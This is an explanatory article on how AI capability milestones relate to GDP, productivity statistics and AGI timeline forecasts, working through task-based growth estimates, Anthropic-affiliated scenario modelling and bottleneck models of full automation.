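# AI capability milestones, economic growth and AGI timeline forecasts

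## Milestones, economic effects and forecasts: what each term means

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) measure their progress by capability milestones, which are stated levels of performance that an AI system reaches, whether or not anyone uses it. Examples include passing a law exam and helping with a research project as well as an expert colleague would. Economists measure the goods and services that a country produces and the labour and equipment that go into them. A system can reach a milestone well before those figures change, and some milestones may have no visible effect on them.

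Forecasters publish dates for future AI, most often for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Two questions connect these forecasts to capability milestones and economic growth. The first is how large an economic effect a given milestone has, and how fast that effect arrives. The second is how the answer should change the forecasts, since some are for a technical achievement and others are for its economic consequences.

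### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of what an economy produces. The official US definition, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, is the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Economists mostly quote GDP in real terms, meaning adjusted for inflation.

GDP counts only final goods and services so that the same work isn't counted twice. Suppose a carmaker pays a law firm to review its supply contracts. The review is an input to the cars, so GDP includes it only as part of their value. If AI does the review in half the time and the carmaker builds no more or better cars, real GDP rises only if the lawyers use the freed hours to produce something else.

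GDP also equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. A new data centre counts as investment while it is being built, before anyone uses the AI that will run in it, although statisticians subtract the value of any imported equipment. Spending on AI can therefore raise GDP for a time without raising productivity.

Productivity compares output with what went into it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the handbook behind the official US figures, describes two main measures. Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the measured inputs taken together, which for the economy as a whole means labour and capital, capital being equipment, buildings, software and the like. TFP growth is what remains after a subtraction:

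TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

In a hypothetical year, output rises 4 percent, labour input stays the same, capital grows 5 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income. Labour productivity rises 4 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises 4 − (0.4 × 5) = 2 percent, because the extra capital accounts for the other 2 percentage points of output growth.

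The difference matters for AI because a country could raise its output per hour just by installing many servers. TFP growth indicates whether it also got more out of its inputs than before. It does not identify the cause, since it also reflects better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses. The Bureau's formula also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale.

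### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-off rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate of output. The two can look identical over a few years.

Suppose AI makes an economy 8 percent more productive and the gain arrives evenly over five years. The fifth root of 1.08 is about 1.015, so annual growth rises by about 1.5 percentage points during those years. An economy that was growing at 2 percent now grows at a little over 3.5 percent. In the sixth year growth returns to 2 percent, but output stays permanently 8 percent above its old path.

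If the extra 1.5 points of growth never stop, output is again about 8 percent above the old path after five years, but about 35 percent above it after twenty and more than double it after fifty. The first five years of data would not distinguish the two cases. Because of this compounding, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) treats the growth rate of productivity as more important than its level in the long run.

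*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses older inventions to explain what decides between the outcomes. The light bulb let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, growth returned to trend. The electric dynamo kept growth up for longer because electric power let factory owners rearrange their plants, and each such follow-on innovation brought its own temporary burst. The compound microscope improved research itself. Baily and colleagues hold that such an invention gives a sustained increase in productivity growth because it lowers the cost of finding new things. They see features of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

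Economists disagree about whether better research tools have a growth effect. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses a model in which a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. Under that assumption, even a tireless expert research assistant would have only a level effect, which would build up over many years. For a lasting rise in growth, research effort would have to keep growing faster than before.

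### From a milestone to a statistic

Six things have to happen before a milestone appears in the national accounts:

1. A system can do the task.
2. It does the task reliably and at a competitive price.
3. Firms adopt it.
4. They reorganise work around it.
5. Output rises.
6. Statisticians record the rise.

Contract review is the example throughout. An AI system that scores well on a set of test contracts has reached a milestone, but it may still do badly on a client's contracts. Baily and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how far scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, carry over to similar practical tasks.

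Automation also depends on cost. In Korinek and colleagues' model, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, the machine or the person. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, the system has to cost less than $50 a contract. Unreliability raises the cost of using AI, because a firm whose lawyers reread everything the system produces pays for both. The relative cost can also change as AI spreads. If AI lowers the wages of people who do this work, they become cheaper to keep on, and if demand raises the rental price of computing equipment, the machine becomes more expensive. Either change delays the automation of some tasks even when the technology has not changed.

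Firms adopt a system gradually, using it for some contracts and not others, so adoption is a share that rises over time. With earlier technologies it often rose slowly. Regulation can slow it, as can a lack of usable data or of staff who know how to use the tool. The delay may be shorter with generative AI because, as the National Academies point out, many businesses already have the data, computing power and cloud services it runs on, and many users encounter it as just another app. This argument applies to access to the tool, and much less to the reorganisation that follows.

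RAND, the US research institute, says AI's productivity gains could require organisational redesign, as well as complementary investment and further scientific advances. For example, a law firm that bills by the hour has little reason to finish a review sooner. Besides buying the software, it may have to change how it charges, how many juniors it hires and who answers for mistakes.

Saving time also doesn't always increase output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes a survey in which workers estimated how much time AI saved them on a task and how their volume of output had changed. The two estimates had almost no correlation. This is weak evidence by itself, because workers' own estimates are only a rough guide to output, but it is what one would expect if people often finish sooner and use the time for something else. Output can also be held back by what economists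 call a bottleneck, a task or input that AI does not speed up and that limits the total. For example, contracts that the firm reviews in minutes may wait weeks for someone to negotiate and sign them. And if the firm lays lawyers off, the economy loses their labour until they find other work.

Official statistics can then miss real gains. Statisticians estimate the output of government, households and nonprofit institutions mainly from their workers' earnings, so the figures tend to show little or no productivity growth, regardless of how productivity actually changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves these sectors out of its main productivity measures for this reason. If a tax office processed twice as many returns with the same staff, its measured output would hardly change. Korinek and colleagues note that what people do with AI at home also lies largely outside GDP.

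GDP figures also contain ordinary measurement error. The Bureau of Economic Analysis separately adds up the incomes and costs that arise in producing GDP. This total should equal GDP in theory, but the two differ in practice because the source data are imperfect and largely independent of each other. An AI effect smaller than that gap would be hard to detect.

Economic models usually reduce the six steps to a few quantities. Korinek and colleagues mainly use the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, the gain per task, and how far AI replaces workers rather than helps them. It is hard to choose values for these quantities because they also have to account for delays from cost, adoption and reorganisation.

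### The events that forecasters predict

A timeline forecast gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for an event. The event can belong to any of the six steps, and it is often hard to tell which one from its name.

AGI has the least consistent meaning of these terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects several definitions in its briefing *AGI*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition is AI that automates nearly all non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that take months. Others define AGI by its economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 percent a year. The term can therefore refer to the start of a process, when AI gains certain abilities, or to the end, when the economic effects appear. The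 AI Futures Project, which published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), has mostly stopped using the term in favour of more narrowly defined events. Where it still plots dates for AGI, it means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding events. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service. Both events therefore require only the second step, a capable system at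 a competitive price, and either could occur while every firm still employed people. Grace and colleagues think some respondents may nevertheless have read the question about occupations as requiring adoption, which might help explain why the answers to the two questions differ so much.

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, take this definition from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They distinguish the term, which describes an outcome, from AGI, which describes a technology. Some writers turn the definition into a threshold, such as growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year. Such a change requires adoption, reorganisation and a rise in output, and if the test is a published GDP figure, statisticians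 must also have measured that rise.

An automated coder is a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as AI that a company developing AGI would keep if forced to choose between using AI for software engineering and keeping all its human software engineers. The company need not dismiss anyone. Because the definition covers only software engineering at companies developing AGI, an automated coder could exist while most of the economy had barely started to use the same system.

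An automated researcher is AI that can do all of AI research and development without human researchers; the AI Futures Project calls its version a superhuman AI researcher. Besides coding skill, the system needs what the group calls research taste, the judgement to set a direction, choose experiments and learn from the results. This is a far higher bar than expert-level research assistance, where people still decide what to study. The term concerns AI software, and an automated researcher would not automatically speed up the laboratory and physical work that drug development and battery chemistry depend on.

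The economic lag strongly affects some of these forecasts and barely affects others. Two people may agree on when an automated coder will exist but disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, because one expects firms to reorganise quickly and the other expects them to take as long as they did with electricity. Evidence on adoption and output is directly relevant to that disagreement, but it is only indirectly relevant to the date of the automated coder, for example through the revenue that funds further AI development.

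*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, estimates when developers would reach early steps such as an automated coder if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible and governments did not intervene to slow it.

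## Estimating growth from the share of tasks AI performs

A forecast date for an automated coder or AGI does not indicate how much output would follow. Economists most often estimate the effect on output with a task-based method. They divide the economy's work into tasks, estimate how many AI will do and how much cheaper it will make each one, and add up the savings. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so it is easy to find the inputs on which published estimates disagree.

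### Hulten's theorem and the worked sum

The method uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose contract review accounts for 1 percent of all spending in an economy and its cost falls by 30 percent. The economy can now produce the same output with 0.3 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.3 percent. Under Hulten's theorem, the total rise in TFP is approximately the sum of the cost reductions across all tasks, each weighted by the task's share of spending.

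When the changes are small, the answer hardly depends on how firms rearrange production once contract review is cheaper. In an efficient economy, an extra hour of labour is already worth about as much in one use as in another, so moving a few hours around adds almost nothing to the original saving. The theorem becomes less accurate when the changes are large, or when monopolies or regulation keep resources out of their best uses.

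For AI, Korinek and colleagues reduce the sum to four factors:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks' instances done with AI × cost saving per instance

An instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract. The calculation includes labour's share because the second factor measures tasks by their share of wages, and wages are only about 60 percent of income.

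Korinek and colleagues work the sum for the middle one of their three scenarios, at the start of 2030. AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, so 12 percent of all task instances involve AI. It lowers the cost of each such instance by 0.45, measured as a difference in natural logarithms. The cost therefore falls to e^−0.45, or about 64 percent of its old level, and an hour of work yields about 57 percent more. The result is

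0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is about 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The model's exact solution is slightly lower, at 2.9 percent, because tasks that become cheaper also shrink as a share of spending when other tasks are poor substitutes for them. The gain is a level effect, equal to about half a percentage point of TFP growth a year when spread over the six years from 2024.

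### Changing one factor at a time

The next table changes one factor and leaves the others at the values above. The low and high values come from Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios.

| Factor | Middle value | Low value | TFP gain | High value | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 30% | 20% | 0.022 | 50% | 0.054 |
| Instances done with AI | 40% | 20% | 0.016 | 60% | 0.049 |
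| Log cost saving per instance | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.80 | 0.058 |
| All three together | | | 0.007 | | 0.144 |

No single change raises the gain above 6 percent, but the three high values together raise it to about 15 percent, and the three low values together cut it to less than 1 percent. Two economists who use the same method but differ by a factor of two and a half or three on each input will therefore reach estimates that differ twentyfold.

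A capability milestone changes only some of the factors. Suppose a new system made AI able to do half of all tasks overnight, but firms still used AI on only 10 percent of instances of those tasks, the model's figure for mid-2026. The gain would be 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.45, or about 1.4 percent. That is less than half the gain in the worked sum, even though the new system is much more capable.

Expert-level research assistance is an even narrower milestone. Korinek and colleagues put research at 3.5 percent of GDP. If AI helped with 40 percent of that work and saved 45 percent on each task, the direct one-time gain would be at most 0.035 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. The true figure would be lower because some research money goes to materials and equipment. Any larger effect has to come from the discoveries the research produces, which this formula leaves out.

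### Why earlier estimates differ

Several well-known estimates date from 2023 and 2024, when the evidence came from early chat systems and coding tools. They are out of date about what AI can do, but they show how much a growth estimate depends on the inputs chosen.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reached one of the lowest figures. The paper first circulated in 2024, so references to "Acemoglu 2024" and "Acemoglu 2025" usually mean the same work. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out its four inputs:

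- Tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP are exposed to AI, meaning that a language model could significantly cut the time they take.
- Using AI is profitable for 23 percent of those tasks.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task.
- Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI, is 57 percent.

The product is 0.007, so TFP rises by 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The abstract of the 2024 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71 percent as an upper limit. Acemoglu argued there that even this could be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Later gains would have to come from hard tasks, where the right decision depends on context and a system has no objective measure of success to learn from.

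Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and the 57 percent but changed the other three inputs, setting exposure at 60 percent, the profitable share at 50 percent and the saving at 40 percent. The product is 0.068, or 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Changing exposure raises the estimate by a factor of 3.0, changing the profitable share by 2.2 and changing the saving by 1.5.

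Aghion and Bunel's case is strongest on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often it would be profitable for US firms to use computer vision at the costs of the time. Keeping that number for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead used the study's projections. The profitable share reaches about 50 percent within a decade if computing costs fall 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they fall 50 percent a year.

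Their exposure figure is more doubtful. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require, and Aghion and Bunel concede that it measures the share of tasks, not their share of GDP. The 40 percent saving comes from studies of programmers, analysts and customer-service agents, whose work suited the tools. Applying it to half of a broad set of tasks assumes that AI will help about as much with work that nobody had tested. Aghion and Bunel also used the lowest and highest values they found in the literature to calculate a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

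Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a higher figure. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, they estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent. They put the gain in US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, according to Bloomberg News' *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. The gain comes from savings on labour, new jobs, and higher productivity among workers who keep their jobs. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that AI could ultimately automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies.

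Goldman's figure is for labour productivity, so it has to be converted to TFP growth before it can go into the formula. Higher TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms add equipment, which raises output per hour further. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by OECD economists, accounts for this with a standard long-run multiplier of 1.5. Dividing Goldman's 1.5 points a year by that multiplier gives about 1 point of TFP growth a year, or 10 percent over the decade. If labour's share is 0.6 and AI affects 25 percent of tasks, the product of the other two factors has to be about 0.67. Even if firms used AI on every instance of those tasks, it would have to cut the cost of each one roughly in half.

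That is a strong assumption for a ten-year forecast, but Goldman's decade begins only once AI is in widespread use, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025*. Its economists forecast that AI would start to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and would add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated productivity gains in each sector under different assumptions about exposure to AI and the speed of adoption. They then accounted for labour and spending moving between sectors, which can lower the total gain. If AI makes software much cheaper but barely changes nursing, a growing share of spending goes to nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025) quotes their result as 0.3 to 0.7 percentage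 points of annual TFP growth in the United States over the next decade.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also used a task-based method. A table from Apollo Academy (2026), part of an investment firm, lists the group's result as a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. The effect on annual growth peaks at 0.1 to 0.2 points because the group assumed gradual diffusion and cautious adoption. Korinek and colleagues list this estimate with those of around 1.5 points a year, but on Apollo's figures it is far smaller and closer to Acemoglu's. However, Apollo's table is not fully reliable, since it gives Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.2 to 0.4 points when their own note has 0.68.

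| Estimate | Main inputs | Published result | TFP growth, points a year | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% exposed, 23% of it profitable, 27% saving | 0.7% TFP over ten years | 0.07 | Fixed, with costs also fixed |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% exposed, 50% of it profitable, 40% saving | 0.68 points of TFP growth a year | 0.68 | Fixed, but computing gets cheaper |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 25% of labour tasks automated eventually | 1.5 points of US labour productivity growth a year | About 1.0 | Set at an assumed eventual level |
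| OECD, from Conversable Economist | Exposure and adoption by sector | 0.3 to 0.7 points of TFP growth a year | 0.3 to 0.7 | Differs between scenarios |
| Penn Wharton, from Apollo Academy | Gradual diffusion, cautious adoption | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.1 to 0.2 at the peak | Growth over time comes from diffusion |

Acemoglu's estimate is the clearest example of one that holds AI capability fixed. It measures the gain from firms adopting AI over ten years, with the technology and its prices as they were in about 2023. Aghion and Bunel relax the assumption about prices, but their exposure ratings and cost savings still describe AI of that period. A new capability milestone would change the inputs to both estimates, mainly the share of tasks AI can perform, but it would not refute them, because neither forecasts what later systems would do.

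People often compare these estimates without converting them to the same time period. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, for example, is a total for ten years, but AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares it with a scenario of Korinek's in which GDP grows 18 percent a year, and describes the difference as 25-fold. On a yearly basis, the difference is more than 200-fold.

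A more recent estimate uses the same framework. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses how people use the company's assistant Claude, implies 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year. These figures are high partly because of the saving per task. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate from conversations with Claude of 1.6 in logs, meaning a task takes a fifth of the time. Changing only this value in the worked sum would raise the TFP gain from 3 percent to about 12 percent. They instead use savings of 0.30 to 0.45 for 2026, in line with field trials and the experience of leading firms. The lower values are more credible for this purpose because a record of a conversation omits the time someone later spends checking and correcting the answer, and because people tend to bring an assistant the tasks it is good at.

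### The Anthropic Institute's model

The worked sum is one line of a larger model that Korinek and colleagues use to calculate US GDP, wages and unemployment up to the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to the model's scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September 2026. The formula is standard, but the inputs deserve more scrutiny because Anthropic sells AI systems and one input comes from the use of its own product.

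The model divides workers into two groups. People in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, make up 62.4 percent of employment, and AI directly affects only their tasks. AI affects other workers, from electricians to care workers, indirectly through prices, wages and the arrival of people looking for new work.

The model adds two inputs to the three AI factors in the worked sum: the automation share, which is the fraction of AI-assisted work that AI does outright, and the number of new tasks for people created per task automated. These inputs affect workers' share of income and how much equipment the economy needs. They do not change the TFP gain in the formula, because a cost saving counts the same whether AI or a person does the work.

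All three scenarios start from the same two estimates for mid-2026. The first is that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, based on the share of working time in each occupation spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly, with assistive use counted at half. This is conservative, since the data are from late 2025 and tasks for which people rarely use Claude count as zero. The second is that AI does 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. Census surveys found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because a firm that uses AI does so for only some of its work. Multiplying the two estimates gives the share of all work that AI does, about 1.4 percent.

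From there, the share of tasks affected and the share of instances done with AI each follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling:

share in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − midpoint)))

The constant k determines how steep the curve is, and the midpoint is the date at which the share reaches half its ceiling. The share of tasks AI affects has a ceiling of 62.4 percent, which represents all cognitive work, and the share of instances done with AI has a ceiling of 100 percent. Each curve has to pass through the reading for 2026 and a value chosen for 2030. In the middle scenario, the share of instances done with AI rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 19 percent at the start of 2028 and 40 percent at the start of 2030. This curve is steepest in late 2030, just after the period the model covers.

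These paths make the scenarios hard to tell apart at first. In the model's curves, AI does about 2, 4 or 7 percent of all work at the start of 2028, depending on the scenario, and 4, 12 or 30 percent two years later.

### Three scenarios for 2030

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
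| Log cost saving per instance | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| TFP, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, relative to no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
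| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI does 4 percent of all work in 2030, while Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6 percent after ten years, and the TFP gain is 0.7 percent in both. The main difference is that the gain comes several years sooner in the modest scenario. The 2026 readings are consistent with both, since 1.4 percent is still well below either share of work.

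In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent a year, above the 4.7 percent of 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. The median answers in a survey of US adults commissioned for the paper imply similar growth.

GDP rises by much more than TFP in every scenario. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent higher and GDP 8.3 percent higher, and most of the difference comes from a 13.8 percent increase in capital. The GDP gain is about 2.7 times the TFP gain, well above the standard multiplier of 1.5. When AI takes over tasks outright, machines have to replace the workers who did them, so the economy needs more capital than it would after an ordinary productivity gain.

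The results therefore depend on how easily the economy can build data centres and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent that capital earns, but acknowledge that nobody has measured this number. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent instead, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher rather than 32 percent, and the average wage falls 9 percent below its path without AI. If capital is available in any quantity at an unchanged return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

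The extreme scenario is the only one in which growth far exceeds historical rates, reaching 15.4 percent over the year to the start of 2030. It makes the demanding assumptions that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work within three and a half years of mid-2026, and that the saving grows until each hour of that work yields more than twice as much. In this scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those in work earn less than they would have without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher, because output has grown and labour there is scarce.

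Even this rate is only about half the 30 percent a year that some writers use as the threshold for transformative AI. It also comes from the steep part of an S-curve. Once AI does nearly all the cognitive work it can do, using it more widely adds nothing, and growth must come from cheaper AI or new ideas. The paper models AI's effect on research, but this adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario.

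Several omissions could make the results too high. Demand never falls short in the model, so laid-off workers do not cause further layoffs by cutting their spending. The model also leaves out financial crises and political resistance. It treats computing equipment as ordinary capital, so a shortage of chips or electricity cannot hold back AI in particular. Workers who change occupation in the model immediately earn the full wage of the new one, although in practice people who lose a long-held job usually take a pay cut.

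Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, better AI does not speed up AI development, except to the extent that the assumed rise in cost savings already includes this effect. Most importantly, the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. AI never affects the physical tasks of construction workers, electricians or cleaners, so these occupations can absorb people who leave office work, and their wages rise. Korinek and colleagues give this as the main reason for stopping at 2030, because the assumption that AI does not affect physical work becomes harder to defend after that.

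## Growth models with full automation: bottlenecks and acceleration

Korinek and colleagues stop their model in 2030 and leave physical work to people. Other economists ask what would happen if AI could do most or all work, including physical work. Hulten's theorem doesn't cover changes that large, so they model how the whole economy produces and invests. In some of these models output nearly doubles every year, while in others growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent over half a century. The models differ mainly in how much of the work AI ends up doing, how soon it does so, and how far an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

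### A workforce that firms can build

An economy can add factories within a few years, but a new worker takes about two decades to raise and train. The case for very fast growth is that AI would remove this limit. If AI can replace people in any job, firms can enlarge the workforce by buying more chips.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, using robots for the physical ones. His calculation starts with 100 million AI workers, each equal to one person, because the world is likely to have computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in 2030. The number of AI workers then doubles every year. If they all work in the United States, the country's effective labour force also roughly doubles each year once AI workers far outnumber people.

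Cunningham uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard textbook formula:

output = TFP × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59, so GDP grows 59 percent in a year. Cunningham gives a rise of one third, which is too low for his own formula. Higher output then funds more capital, and growth gradually climbs towards 100 percent a year. If capital starts at 2.5 times annual output, and if each year firms invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out, growth is about 60 percent in the first year and 75 percent in the fifth.

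Slow adoption would delay this growth but not prevent it. Cunningham assumes that firms close only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, which would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. But potential output doubles every year, so the gap soon grows so large that closing even 3.5 percent of it adds a lot to actual output. Under these assumptions, actual output grows 3.5 percent in the first year, 21 percent in the third and 56 percent in the fifth.

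The calculation depends on uncertain premises. One chip may not do the work of one person, and the AI workforce can keep doubling only if chip factories and power supplies keep up. Cunningham himself expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave a more formal version of the argument in 2023. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) summarises it as two mechanisms. Under constant returns to scale, doubling labour and capital together doubles output, so explosive growth only requires firms to add AI workers and equipment fast enough. Under increasing returns, doubling both inputs more than doubles output, because a larger workforce also discovers more ideas that everyone can use. The argument therefore does not depend entirely on AI speeding up research.

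### Epoch's GATE model

Potlogea and Ho's own evidence comes from GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI. In GATE, investment pays for more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which expand the AI workforce and the share of tasks it can do. This raises output, which pays for further investment. The model sets AI investment at the level that would be optimal for the economy, regardless of what firms actually spend.

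In the default run, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such large effects so far short of full automation.

The default run also has growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

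GATE's dates assume far more investment in AI than the world is making. The model puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, and the first two brakes together lower it only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres and see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But investors may also see obstacles that the model leaves out, such as future regulation or the cost of automating physical tasks. GATE also omits slow adoption, robotics and market power, although it leaves out TFP growth too, which would make output grow faster. The model is more useful for showing how large the effects of partial automation could be than for predicting when they will occur.

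### How much output rises when tasks become free

The case against explosive growth is that AI's abundant output would run into bottlenecks. Economists usually represent these with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose the tasks that AI will take over account for a share s of spending today, and all other tasks for 1 − s. Let a and b be the amounts of each that the economy performs, with today's amounts set to 1. Output relative to today is

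Y = [s × a^((e−1)/e) + (1−s) × b^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

The elasticity of substitution between two groups of tasks, e, measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. As e approaches 0, the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. If e is above 1, the economy could produce output with only one group. Models with bottlenecks use values between 0 and 1.

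At e = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (s/a + (1−s)/b). Suppose a legal business spends 30 percent of its budget on reviewing contracts and 70 percent on negotiating them. If it does ten times as much review and the same amount of negotiation, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.7), or 1.37 times its old level. Unlimited review would raise output to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times its old level, so the first tenfold increase brings most of the gain.

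The same thing happens for any e below 1. The exponent (e−1)/e is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as a grows without limit. The rest depends on what the displaced workers do. If they do nothing else, b stays at 1 and output becomes

Y = (1−s)^(−e/(1−e))

If they move to the remaining tasks, and labour is the only input, the same workforce now covers only a share 1 − s of the tasks. The amount of work on each rises to b = 1/(1−s), which multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s):

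Y = (1−s)^(−1/(1−e))

At s = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the two factors are 1.43 and 2.04. The table gives other cases, including GATE's elasticity of about 0.606. Each cell shows the factor with labour left in place, then with labour moved.

| Elasticity e | 30% of tasks free | 50% of tasks free | 90% of tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 / 1.56 | 1.19 / 2.38 | 1.8 / 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 / 1.66 | 1.35 / 2.69 | 2.7 / 27 |
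| 0.5 | 1.43 / 2.04 | 2.00 / 4.00 | 10 / 100 |
| 0.606 | 1.73 / 2.47 | 2.90 / 5.81 | 35 / 345 |

The higher figures are generous because they assume a displaced lawyer would do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them. But they help explain why growth accelerates early in GATE. A 2.47-fold rise in output over five years is growth of about 20 percent a year. At e = 0.3, the same amount of automation gives about 11 percent a year.

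### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that limit output "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans.

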